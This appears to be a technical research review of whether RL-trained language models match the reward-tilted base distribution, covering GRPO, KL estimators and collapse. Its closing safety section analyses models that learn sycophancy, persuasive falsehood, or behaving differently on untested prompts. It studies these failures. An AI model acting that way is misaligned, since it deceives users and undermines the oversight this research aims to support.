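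Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested real language models on a path-finding task in which the correct routes pass through different categories of words, such as birds or fruits. They drew 64 answers per problem and counted the categories that appeared. Self-distillation produced the fewest categories. GRPO also produced fairly few, and adding a bonus for using different routes raised its count. The comparison doesn't include the starting model's count, so we can't tell whether GRPO reduced variety or the starting model had little to begin with.

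On science questions, self-distilled Qwen3-8B was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for GRPO. With 16 attempts per question, however, it solved only 78.7% of the questions, compared with 83.6% for GRPO. The self-distilled models still had more entropy in their choice of individual tokens. A model can vary its wording while repeating the same idea, so token entropy is a poor substitute for measuring the proportions of whole answers.

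### What changes token by token

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a team at Alibaba compared models' next-token probabilities before and after RLVR, at every position in answers written by the trained model. The starting model was Qwen2.5-32B. One trained version, from the SimpleRL project, used GRPO, and the other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. On competition problems, the trained model's distribution was nearly identical to the starting model's at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distribution at many more positions.

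Where the distributions clearly differed, training mostly reordered the base model's top candidates. The trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. It was also the base model's most likely token about 30% of the time.

The few changed positions had a large effect on accuracy. The team tested this by letting one model write an answer and swapping in the other model's choice where the two disagreed strongly. The table shows approximate accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition.

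| Trained model | Swap | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained choices into base answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base choices into trained answers | 29 (5%) | 26% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained choices into base answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base choices into trained answers | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | Under 8.5% |

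*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a companion study, chose the positions by the log-ratio of the sampled token. Replacing about 10% of the base model's tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. The tokens whose log-probability rose most tended to be unlikely under both models, and excluding unlikely tokens from sampling during training lowered performance. Rare tokens can therefore matter even though the models' top candidates largely overlap.

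An exact tilt would also change few tokens. With a pass/fail reward and a small β, it multiplies a token's probability by the ratio of the chance of success after that token to the chance before it. Most tokens in a solution barely affect whether it succeeds, so their probabilities should barely change. Sparse changes are therefore what we should see if the claim is true, but many policies that are not tilts would also show them.

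Overlap at each token also doesn't mean that the base model is likely to write the whole answer. Suppose an answer contains 30 decisive positions, and at each one training raises the probability of the base model's second choice from 30% to 90%. Every token is among the base model's top two. The trained model makes all 30 of these choices in about one in 24 answers, while the base model does so in about one in 5 quadrillion.

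Counts of changed tokens can also hide the near-loss of a method. Suppose a problem has an algebraic and a geometric solution, both always correct, and the model commits to one with its first word. The reference model picks each half the time, but the trained model picks algebra 95% of the time. Only one position in a thousand-token answer has changed, and both words were already top candidates, but the trained policy is clearly not a tilt by correctness, which would have kept the even split.

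The change would show up in the log-ratios of complete answers, which should be equal but are 0.64 for algebra and −2.30 for geometry. A tester should draw the answers from the reference model, because the trained model writes the geometric solution only one time in twenty.

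## Which departures come from the training procedure?

A trained model can differ from the tilted distribution because training fell short of the optimum, in which case more steps, more samples or a more flexible network should shrink the difference. It can also differ because the code optimises something other than the stated objective, in which case longer training moves the model closer to the wrong distribution. Each cause has a distinct effect, and a controlled experiment can isolate most of them.

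### Stopping before the optimum

An unfinished run can still produce an exact tilt. Suppose training changes each output's log-probability at a rate of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_0(y)), minus the average of that quantity, as natural-gradient methods approximately do. After time t, the log-ratio is r(y)(1 − exp(−βt))/β plus a constant, so the policy is always an exact tilt, with an effective β of β/(1 − exp(−βt)). Plotted against reward, the log-ratios lie on a straight line with a slope below 1/β. The time needed to get close to the full slope grows as 1/β, so runs with a small β are the most likely to end too early.

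Ordinary gradient ascent takes a different path. If a policy stores one adjustable score θ(y) for each output y and gives that output probability proportional to exp(θ(y)), the gradient of the mean reward with respect to θ(y) is π(y)(r(y) − E_π[r]). Because of the factor π(y), the score of a common correct answer rises faster than that of a rare one with the same reward.

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, with probabilities of 30% and 15%, and one wrong answer with 55%. Let θ be an answer's score. Under a pass/fail reward without a penalty, the difference between the two correct answers' values of exp(−θ) stays constant during training, and so does the sum of all three scores. These two conditions imply that the ratio between the correct answers' probabilities rises from 2:1 to about 11:1 by the time success reaches 99%. This happens even with exact gradients, no sampling and no limit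 on what the policy can represent.

A penalty eventually restores the ratio, but the factor π(y) also slows the recovery. Suppose two correct answers start at 50% each and one then falls to one in ten million. With β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, that answer's probability takes about 200 million steps to grow by a factor of e.

Dymetman observed such a collapse in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, using a model of three-token sequences that was small enough for exact gradients and flexible enough to represent the filtered model. At small β, training from the reference model still ended near a single output. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. In a model this flexible, the gradient is zero only at π*, so training must have nearly stalled at the collapsed policies. Changing the starting point is a good control experiment because the optimum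 doesn't depend on it.

Sampling noise also limits how close training gets to the target policy π*. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) trained a simple table of probabilities on a fixed reward with a KL penalty and computed KL(π‖π*) throughout. With a correct gradient estimate, the divergence fell and then levelled off, reaching a lower value when each update used more samples. A plateau is therefore weak evidence of a different target unless it remains at the same level when the batch size increases.

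### Rare outputs that training never samples

Policy-gradient methods learn from the policy's own outputs. If the policy answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 sampled answers contain no correct answer. GRPO gets no reward signal from such a group because every answer's score equals the group average. Updates that raise the probability of other outputs can also make the unsampled correct answers even less likely.

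Losses of this kind should mainly affect outputs that were already rare, shrink as groups get larger, and differ between random seeds. This mechanism fits Zhou's explanation that the boundary prompts were lost because small groups seldom include correct answers to them.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyses the problem in a simple model, a mixture of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. The optimum of its reinforcement-learning objective keeps both. With small batches, however, consecutive updates may contain no samples of old behaviour, which the paper calls "old-mode starvation". Replaying old samples with bounded importance weights remedies this without changing the expected gradient.

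Replay can test whether sampling during training reduces the policy's diversity. A tester could draw a tenth of each batch from π_0 and the rest from the policy π, then weight each output by π(y) divided by its probability under this mixture. The weights keep the objective the same, and none can exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. So any diversity that replay preserves would otherwise have been lost to sampling. Replay must start early because it doesn't speed up the recovery of an output that has almost vanished.

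### Parameters shared between prompts

An update for one prompt also changes a network's behaviour on others. Liu's analysis of shared strategies showed that this effect alone can lower success on some prompts.

Repeating the training with different random seeds helps distinguish interference from missed samples. Interference should hurt the same prompts in every run, and prompts that depend on the same method should gain or lose together. The decisive control is to train a separate copy of the model, or a separate small adapter, on each prompt while keeping the reward, β and the number of samples per prompt fixed. If the departure disappears, sharing parameters across prompts caused it. Zhao and colleagues found the largest divergences in a task that used one network for thousands of targets, but that task also differed from the others in other ways.

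The two-curve model in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* suggests when interference should be small. If the old curve is already correct, training on the combined target disturbs it only through its overlap with the new curve. The measure of overlap is exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. It falls from 0.61 at δ = 2 to 0.01 at δ = 6. But each curve in this model has its own parameters, whereas behaviours in a language model share most of theirs, so they may interfere even when the outputs look nothing alike.

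### When the model cannot represent the target

A network generates text one token at a time, so it may be unable to reproduce a distribution defined by even a simple rule about the whole text. Dymetman argues that, with pass/fail rewards, this limitation is much more damaging when β is small.

Let f be the filtered model and p the reference model's success rate. As β approaches zero, the tilt converges to f in one direction of the KL divergence:

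KL(f‖π*) = log( 1 + ((1 − p)/p) exp(−1/β) )

For p = 50%, this is 0.13 nats at β = 0.5 and 0.00005 nats at β = 0.1. In the other direction, KL(π*‖f) is infinite for every positive β, because π* gives wrong outputs some probability and f gives them none. It is infinite even when the two distributions are nearly the same, as at β = 0.1, where π* gives wrong outputs a total probability of only 0.005%. Ordinary language models also give every output some probability, so KL(π‖f) would be infinite for them too and can't serve as a training loss.

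Training can instead minimize KL(π‖π*), which adds a penalty of 1/β nats for each unit of probability on wrong outputs. At small β, this penalty outweighs the other terms. Dymetman illustrates the effect with five outputs, whose reference probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are valid, so the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The table compares several policies by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of outputs.

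| Policy | Valid outputs | Distance from filtered model | Drift (nats) | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.986 |
| Near-copy of the filtered model | 93% | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| 88% on the third output | 98% | 0.54 | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.956 |
| Always the first output | 100% | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.954 |

The filtered model has the highest objective value in both columns. If the network can't represent it, the lopsided policy with 98% valid outputs scores higher than the near-copy with 93% when β is below about 0.064. At β = 0.02, even a policy that always gives the first output scores higher than the near-copy.

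Dymetman then trained a toy language model that generates three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are valid. About 35% of the reference model's samples are valid. In the trained policy, the third token can depend on the second but not on the first, so the policy can't represent the filtered model.

With exact gradients and β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on the sequences 000, 111 and 222. It put 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1, and 99.6% at β = 0.01. The policy's final distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, although a policy of the same design could get within about 0.37. Eight random reference models gave the same general pattern.

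The restricted design, to which Dymetman attributes the collapse, can explain only part of it. The restricted policy can choose any probabilities for the first token and then copy it twice, so it can produce 000, 111 and 222 without writing anything invalid. The filtered model gives these three sequences about 51% of its probability in total, and 000 alone about 33%. Keeping all three in proportion therefore takes about 1.7 nats of drift, compared with 2.2 for always writing 000. Both policies write only valid sequences, so the three-sequence policy, which drifts less, has the higher objective value at every β. Training found it at β = 0.2 but not at β = 0.1. The design accounts for the loss of the other six valid sequences, but the collapse from three sequences to one is an optimisation failure, like the stall in the more flexible model.

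To test whether a real network's architecture can represent π* well enough, one can fit the network to exact samples from π* by supervised learning. A good fit on fresh samples shows that it can.

### Training on the filtered model directly

Kruszewski and colleagues avoid the infinite divergence by choosing a different loss. Their method samples an output from the policy and gives it a reward proportional to

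( f(y)/π(y) )^(1−α) − 1

At α = 0, the method minimises KL(f‖π), and a correct output to which the policy assigns a quarter of its target probability gets a reward of 3. At α = 0.999, the same output gets 0.001, almost the same reward as a correct output already at its target probability. Wrong outputs get −1 in both cases. A low α therefore rewards the policy for recovering correct outputs that it produces too rarely, while an α near 1 mostly rewards correctness.

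The experiments used the Lean theorem-proving task described earlier. The table shows the share of test theorems that the models proved in 1 and in 256 attempts.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Their method, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| Their method, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

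Two points is only four test theorems, but the difference between low and high α is larger. None of these models is close to the filtered model, which would never fail on a theorem that the starting model can prove. Training lasted 200 updates, or about three passes through the problems, so the models may have been approaching similar optima by different paths.

Kruszewski and colleagues propose testing this in future work by starting training with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model covers more theorems than one trained at a high α throughout, the training path affects coverage. Otherwise, the limits of the network are the more likely cause.

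### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

No amount of training removes a difference that comes from a changed objective. GRPO's rescaling of rewards is the best-understood example. For a large group of answers sampled from a policy with success rate q, it widens the reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1/√(q(1 − q)).

With a correctly implemented penalty towards π_0, the best next policy is a tilt of π_0 that raises the log-odds of success by this gap divided by β. That policy generates the next group, which changes the gap. The process settles when the success rate p′ reproduces itself:

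log( p′/(1 − p′) ) = log( p/(1 − p) ) + 1/( β √(p′(1 − p′)) )

where p is the reference model's success rate. Mroueh adds a small constant under the root to keep the gap finite, and proves that every solution is above p. There can be several solutions. The table shows the one that small updates approach from the reference model at β = 1.

| Reference success rate | Ordinary tilt | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
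| 1% | 2.7% | 15% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% |
| 50% | 73% | Nearly 100% |

Correct answers keep their proportions, but the shifts in log-odds are unequal. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the objective that produces these shifts. Apart from the penalty, GRPO with large groups and pass/fail rewards maximises 2 arcsin √p′ on each prompt instead of p′. The derivative of 2 arcsin √p′ with respect to p′ is the gap in the equation.

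The effect depends on group size. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that with groups of two, rescaling preserves only which answer has the higher reward. For pass/fail rewards, the expected score is then 1 − q for a correct answer and −q for a wrong one. The gap is always 1, so the equal shift of 1/β returns. A tester could confirm the cause by changing the group size as well as by removing the division.

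Mroueh compared the fixed points with a training run of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with β = 0.1. Average success on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The gap between the observed and predicted rates narrowed and then levelled off, which Mroueh attributes to statistical and computational errors. At this β, the formula predicts near-certain success on any question that the reference model solves at least 2% of the time. If the trained model still often failed such a question, its success rate there was far from the fixed point. For the image generator, the fixed-point formula fit worse than an equal shift.

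Some programs subtract the KL penalty from the reward before the rescaling. Yao and colleagues show that this alters GRPO's own objective, and they report that training collapses. Subtracting the penalty first does have one theoretical advantage for reaching the tilt, which is that the policy stops changing once it equals π*. At that point, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every output, so all the rescaled scores are zero. Close to π*, however, the standard deviation is also nearly zero, and dividing by it magnifies the noise, which may contribute to the collapse.

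### Clipping

PPO and GRPO use clipping, which stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once it has moved too far, often by 20%, from its value when the batch was sampled. The analyses by Mroueh and by Vojnovic and Yun omit clipping. Vojnovic and Yun justify the omission for small updates, which never reach the limit. Clipping also has no effect once the policy has settled, because the old and new probabilities are then equal.

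Clipping is therefore more likely to change the path training takes than the optimum. With a 20% limit, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it reaches the limit, while one at 90% can rise to nearly 100%. The rare token's odds can grow by only about a fifth, but the common token's odds can grow without bound. When training makes several noisy updates per batch, this asymmetry could favour common outputs. Repeating the run with much smaller steps would test this.

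### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Programs usually estimate the drift from sampled outputs. The common estimates are k1 = ℓ, k2 = ℓ²/2 and k3 = ℓ + w − 1, where ℓ = log(π(y)/π_0(y)) and w = π_0(y)/π(y). On average, k1 and k3 equal the drift. But training needs the gradient of the drift, and an estimate that is correct on average can have the wrong gradient, because changing the policy also changes which outputs it produces.

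Tang and Munos derive the gradient that results when a program adds each estimate to the loss and differentiates it. The gradient of k1 averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. The k2 estimate gives the right gradient even though its value is biased. The k3 estimate, which GRPO uses, gives the gradient of the reversed divergence KL(π_0‖π). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results.

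The optimum with the reversed penalty is

π(y) = β π_0(y) / (λ − r(y))

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the four-output example at β = 1, this gives 0.234, 0.264, 0.132 and 0.370. The last output gets twice the 0.177 that it has under the tilt, while outputs 2 and 3 keep their ratio of 2 to 1. With a pass/fail reward and β = 1, the new success rate is simply √p, so 1% becomes 10% instead of the tilt's 2.7%.

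Tang and Munos confirmed this in their table of probabilities. With the k3 loss, the policy converged to the optimum of the reversed penalty, and its divergence from π* levelled off at a higher value than with correct gradients. They warn that popular open-source training programs, including TRL and Open Instruct, may contain such errors.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that k3 gives a biased gradient whether it is put in the loss or in the reward. Inside the reward, k3 contributes the gradient of KL(π‖π_0) minus that of KL(π_0‖π). These divergences are almost equal while the policy is near the reference model, so the penalty starts out very weak.

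The choice of KL estimator can also determine whether training works. In an ablation on diffusion language models, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that only k2 allowed stable and effective learning. With k1, the estimated divergence became negative and the gradients grew out of control.

Real training programs also apply the penalty token by token. An early token affects which later tokens the model writes, and so how much drift they add. Tang and Munos explain that a separate loss for each token ignores this effect, so it gives only part of the gradient even when each token's estimate is correct. Yao and colleagues restore the missing part by adding all the later log-ratios in the answer to each token's penalty. In their main test, on mathematical reasoning with a large model, this raised pass@16 and reduced drift compared with the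 usual token losses. They kept the division by the standard deviation, so their target is still not the ordinary tilt.

Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO recovers the standard optimum if it uses the correct KL penalty and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### Moving the reference or dropping the penalty

Some runs periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Successive exact tilts combine into one, so the policy's log-ratios against the original model rise more steeply with reward after every reset, and training never settles on the tilt for the stated β. A tester can detect this by comparing the policy with both the original and the latest reference.

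Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, counter this drift in image generators by adding a second penalty towards a fixed initial model. The effect on the optimum is easy to derive. Let β_1 be the weight of the penalty towards the moving reference and β_2 the weight towards π_0. If s is the tilt's current strength, meaning the slope of log-ratio against reward, an exact update changes it to

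(β_1 s + 1)/(β_1 + β_2)

The value of s settles at 1/β_2, so the moving reference affects only the speed of training, and the final model is the ordinary tilt at β_2. In practice, Zhu and colleagues anchor training to a version of the initial model that follows prompts more strongly, so the target is a tilt of that version.

Dropping the penalty removes the unique target for pass/fail rewards, so the outcome depends on the path, and nothing restores a lost answer.

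### From observation to likely cause

Several causes can act in the same run, so each pattern in the left column is only a reason to try the matching experiment in the right column.

| Observation | Likely cause | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratios lie on a straight line with a slope below 1/β | Training stopped early | Train longer |
| The slope exceeds 1/β and grows with each reset | Accumulated tilts | Keep the reference fixed |
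| Divergence from π* levels off, at a lower value with bigger batches | Gradient noise | Increase the batch further |
| Different seeds lose different equally rewarded outputs | Missed samples | Larger groups or weighted replay |
| The same prompts lose success in every seed | Shared parameters | Train on each prompt separately |
| Supervised training on samples from π* also fails | Limited network | Use a more flexible network |
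| Log-odds shifts vary with success rate, but correct answers keep their proportions | Division by the standard deviation, or the k3 loss | Remove each in turn |
| π_0(y)/π(y) is a straight-line function of reward | The k3 loss | Use k2 on whole outputs |
| Drift keeps growing although β is positive | The k1 loss or reference resets | Check the penalty's gradient |

### A test that could separate the causes

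The cleanest test would use a task with few enough outputs to list, such as choosing a number from 1 to 100, and block all other text in both the reference model and the policy. The tester could then compute π*, Z and both KL divergences exactly. Several outputs with unequal reference probabilities should share the same reward, and others should have intermediate rewards. The tester can then use one run to check whether equally rewarded outputs keep their relative probabilities from the reference model and whether log(π/π_ref) is linear in reward.

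The tester should fix the reward, reference model and β in advance, and train until the policy's divergence from the target distribution stops falling. With rewards between 0 and 1, sweeping β from about 1 down to 0.01 would show where the policy stops matching the target. If the mismatch appears only at small β, restarting from the policy trained at a larger β would test whether training had stalled.

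Another useful test is to fit the network to exact samples from π* and start a training run from there. If the policy stays at π* but a run from π_0 never reaches it, the departure comes from the path training takes from π_0. If the policy steadily moves away from π* even with larger batches, the training procedure has a different target.

The experiment should include at least two algorithms that target the same tilt. One could be a plain policy gradient with the correct penalty on whole outputs and no division by the standard deviation. The other could adapt the method of Zhu and colleagues, who subtract the group average from both the rewards and β times the log-ratios, then train the model to match the two. The subtraction cancels log Z, and the loss is zero only if the sampled outputs satisfy the straight-line rule. If both algorithms reach π* but GRPO fails on the same task, the failure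 must come from GRPO. If both end at the same wrong distribution, the most likely causes are the network or its shared parameters.

Tang and Munos have done the core of this test with a policy stored as a table of probabilities, and correct gradients brought that policy close to π*. Repeating the test with a language model, first on one prompt and then on many, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the network.

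## Why does it matter for safety whether the claim holds?

If RLHF only conditions a text predictor, the trained model is dangerous mainly when it predicts what a dangerous author would write, and safety researchers can concentrate on choosing the right condition. But reassuring arguments about predictors may not apply if RLHF produces something else, such as a system that pursues goals, which may also work against its operators.

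### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

*Conditioning Predictive Models* defines the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" as the idea that a model trained with RLHF is well described as a predictor that implements some conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than, for example, as an agent. This hypothesis is broader than the claim that a policy equals the tilted distribution, because it covers how the model generalises to prompts it wasn't trained on. It is also vaguer, because any condition would satisfy it.

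The hypothesis is part of a proposal for getting useful work out of predictive models by having them predict what people would write. A model that only imitates people is unlikely to exceed them, but a predictor could write what more capable people would write if it were conditioned on something that implied such people existed. A prompt can condition the model on a direct observation, such as the first page of a document, while RLHF could condition it on an indirect one, such as "the text that follows meets this standard", with the reward determining which text is accepted.

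If RLHF policies equal reward-conditioned sampling from the base model, training with a KL penalty is a practical way to condition a predictor. Anyone who wants RLHF to produce something other than a predictor would still get one, along with its risks, such as predicting what a dangerous AI would write. If the hypothesis is false, even a well-chosen condition gives little assurance that the model is safe.

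*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats mode collapse as a warning that trained models may differ from the Bayesian limit in other, worse ways. It also suggests that some collapse may be desirable, since a pretrained model assigns some probability to text that no human would write. It cites the experiments of Gao and colleagues as possible support for the hypothesis, because model size mostly changed the starting level of true reward, as if larger models simply had better priors. But it concedes that other hypotheses might predict the same result.

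### Conditioning on the wrong event

Even a perfectly conditioned predictor may be conditioned on the wrong thing. Training for helpfulness could condition it on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both fit the same high rewards.

A stronger tilt can turn a mostly sincere model into one that flatters almost every time. Suppose 80% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are sincere and 20% are flattering. Raters approve each sincere answer with probability 50% and each flattering one with probability 90%. If the reward is the log of the approval rate, the tilted distribution is 31% flattering at β = 1. At β = 0.1, which is equivalent to requiring approval from ten independent raters, it is 99% flattering. Both distributions are exact tilts of the reference model, so the hypothesis could hold even for an untrustworthy model.

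*Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends asking people to estimate the probability that an output has some yes/no property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, so that the condition is at least explicit. Otherwise, it recommends a bounded reward, which limits how far training can move the model.

### Conditioning on ratings instead

Some researchers prefer to condition explicitly, by training a model on rated text and prompting it with a high rating. They argue that RLHF teaches a model to steer text towards reward and to remove any variation that affects the score, whereas a model of rated text is still trained to reproduce a distribution. The user can also ask for a high rating that people regularly earn, which avoids the extreme scores where the raters' errors matter most.

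Reward-conditioned sampling resembles a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% can make an output at most 100 times as likely, so a harmful output that occurs once in a million samples can rise to at most one in 10,000. For rewards between 0 and 1, weighting outputs by exp(reward/β) with β = 0.1 could raise the same output to about one in 45.

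In the comments on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022), a forum post about RLHF as a safety strategy, LawrenceC gives an example in which the two kinds of selection differ enormously. The example has a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. If we keep only sentences that score above 99, about one in 10,000 of the samples we keep is the adversarial one. The tilt produces it that rarely only if β is at least 21,700, and the average reward of the ordinary sentences then rises only from 50 to 50.04.

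Clipping rewards at 100 mostly fixes this. At β = 0.5, the tilt and the filter then both have a mean reward of 99.5, and the tilt produces the adversarial sentence about once in 5,000 samples.

LawrenceC also points out that quantilization and KL-regularised reinforcement learning are each optimal for some worst case. Taylor proved in 2015 that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility subject to a limit on how much it can increase harm under any cost function. KL-regularised reinforcement learning is optimal against an adversary who may choose any reward close enough to the proxy. The better choice depends on which kind of error one expects.

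Explicit conditioning requires learning the whole distribution of rated text, which is harder than finding text that scores well, and performance tends to suffer. Prompting for a rating higher than any in the data may also lead to unpredictable behaviour.

Critics of the approach question whether reinforcement learning is especially prone to create agents. Pretraining already teaches a model to imitate people who had goals, as does fine-tuning on examples of skilled work. Supervised training doesn't guarantee variety either, as the collapse of text-davinci-002 showed. One reply is that the ratio π/π_0 looks like the policy of an agent that steers the text but can drift only so far from the base model. However, every fine-tuned model has such a ratio, including one trained purely by imitation, so the ratio can't be used to tell which models are agents.

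### Should a model keep the spread or give the best answer?

On the Bayesian account, the base model's variety is worth keeping. When a reader suggested that better exploration might prevent collapse, Korbak replied that "the optimal policy itself is the problem". Other commenters on Korbak's post disagreed, arguing that the best action is usually not random and that a model should give the answer that looks best given what it knows. In their view, if users want ten different answers, the reward should measure variety directly, and closeness to web text is only a convenient substitute.

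A simple example illustrates the critics' case. A problem has two candidate answers, exactly one of which is right, and the model assigns them well-calibrated probabilities of 60% and 40%.

| Policy | Solved in one try | Solved within two tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the likelier answer | 60% | 60% |
| Samples in proportion to probability | 52% | 76% |
| Gives the likelier answer, then the other if it fails | 60% | 100% |

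Random sampling helps only when the second attempt can't take the first into account. A policy rewarded for solving the problem given that earlier attempts failed would do better than either fixed policy.

Korbak defends the spread on other grounds. Web text contains human knowledge and values, so it may already be roughly aligned with what people want. Training then only has to adjust the base model, and the reward model only has to be accurate on text similar to web text. A Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly, and the prior limits the damage from its mistakes. Another participant went further, arguing that feedback on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, may never be good enough to optimise without such a limit.

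Korbak thinks the dispute is ultimately about what the model is for. If the model is a decision-maker that acts in an environment, a single best action in each situation may be exactly what we want, and staying close to the original text is only a means to that end. But if it is a conversational oracle, staying close to human knowledge and inference may be valuable in itself.

The two sides differ less in practice than this suggests, because when β is small, even the exact posterior nearly always gives the top-scoring answer, unless several answers tie for the top score.

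### Can training break the link between truth and approval?

The commenter davidad gives a more specific reason to prefer filtering. Raters tend to approve of a confident, well-argued fabrication more than of "I don't know". Ordinary text that looks well reasoned is more likely to be correct, and a pretrained model reproduces some of that correlation. According to davidad, reinforcement learning breaks the correlation by training the model towards whatever raters reward, while filtering finished outputs preserves it.

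Buck replies that a policy trained with a KL penalty should end up as the exact tilt, which doesn't generally seem worse in this respect than best-of-n. In support of this, the tilt preserves the relative proportions of equally rewarded outputs, so among outputs with any given approval score, the share that is true is the same as in the reference model. The same holds for a threshold filter and for best-of-n with random tie-breaking, so the methods differ only in how often each score occurs.

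If average truthfulness is a linear function of the score, all these methods give the same average truthfulness at the same mean score. If the relation is curved, either the tilt or best-of-n may do better. Buck makes the same point more generally, saying that which one has the worse problem depends on the joint distribution of score and true value.

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, constructed a case where training does break the correlation between truth and persuasiveness. A model mixes the outputs of three submodules. Submodule A adds to both truth and persuasiveness, B only to truth, and C only to persuasiveness. The raters see only persuasiveness, and training can change only the weights of the mix, which must add up to 1. The table shows the result for equal starting weights and independent, normally distributed outputs. Each output has a standard deviation of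 1, and the means are 1 for A and B and 2 for C.

| Method | Mean persuasiveness | Mean truth |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Keeping outputs with a persuasiveness of 2 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Exact tilt by persuasiveness, β = 0.22 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Reinforcement learning on the weights, no penalty | 2.00 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning puts all the weight on C, the most persuasive submodule, and truthfulness is lost. The exact tilt matches the filter, but this model can't represent it, because the tilt raises the averages without changing the spread and no choice of weights does that. Paul Christiano replies that with a KL penalty, only such a capability limit can cause this mismatch, which is true for a policy that reaches its optimum. Marks doubts that the example explains the over-optimisation seen in practice, because best-of-n also over-optimises and the example doesn't explain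 why.

Erik Jenner makes a similar point with two correlated normal variables, a score X and a true value Y. Picking the highest X from 1,000 draws also tends to give a high Y, but a parameter change that shifts only the mean of X does not change Y. The KL penalty discourages such a change. Suppose both variables have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The average X for the best of 1,000 draws is 3.24 above the mean. Tilting the distribution to raise the mean of X by that amount also raises the mean of Y by 1.62, with a KL divergence of 5.2 nats. Raising X alone by the same amount gives a divergence of 7.0 nats. An exact optimiser would therefore not choose a policy that raises X alone, because its divergence is 1.75 nats higher for the same score.

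So the exact tilt rules out davidad's problem on a prompt if the penalty is present, the network can represent the tilt, and training reaches it. The measured departures show that training often doesn't reach it. In the same thread, davidad predicted one such failure, in which a policy trained on a pass/fail reward would collapse before a weak penalty could restore the correlations. LawrenceC replied that the penalty should then be stronger. Dymetman's toy experiments later showed both this kind of collapse and a large improvement from starting at a higher β.

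The guarantee also preserves only the relation already present in the reference model, so it doesn't protect against cases like the earlier example of persuasive nonsense.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) identifies a related weakness in penalties that tie a policy to a purely predictive model when the reward is wrong, even if only rarely. If a trusted person would never take some action, a penalty based on that person's actual behaviour would be infinite for a policy that takes it. But a model predicting the person may give the action a probability of one in a thousand, because it has limited evidence. Always taking the action then adds only 6.9 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.69, which a mistaken reward can easily exceed.

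### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

Many mechanisms can produce the same output distribution. Rejection sampling only discards finished answers, whereas ETS, the training-free sampler described earlier, looks ahead by scoring simulated completions. This is planning in a fairly ordinary sense, yet its outputs approach the same tilted distribution. If someone changed the scoring rule, ETS's outputs would immediately shift to match it, but the outputs of a network already trained on the old rule would not.

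Models with identical outputs can also differ internally in ways that affect safety tools. For example, one model could be trained by reinforcement learning to score well on a probe that reads truthfulness from its internal activations, and a second model trained only to copy the first one's text. Their answers could match perfectly, but the probe's readings would be less reliable for the first model because only its activations were trained to score well on the probe.

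A match on the tested prompts also doesn't guarantee a match on other prompts. If a tester finds no departure on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, the departure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.1%. The test gives no such limit for other kinds of prompts, including any that a model might treat as an opportunity to behave differently.

The size of a policy's departure from the tilt is a poor guide to its danger. A policy that behaves harmfully once in a thousand answers, where the tilt would do so once in a billion, has a divergence KL(π‖π*) of only 0.013 nats if it otherwise matches the tilt exactly. Dropping one of two equally likely paraphrases harms nobody, yet it gives a divergence of 0.69 nats.

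A departure from reward-conditioned sampling also doesn't show that the model has become an agent. The k3 loss, for example, leads to a different optimum purely because of how the program estimates a gradient. Evidence of goal-directed behaviour would have to come from other experiments, such as blocking a model's usual route to an outcome and checking whether it finds a new one.
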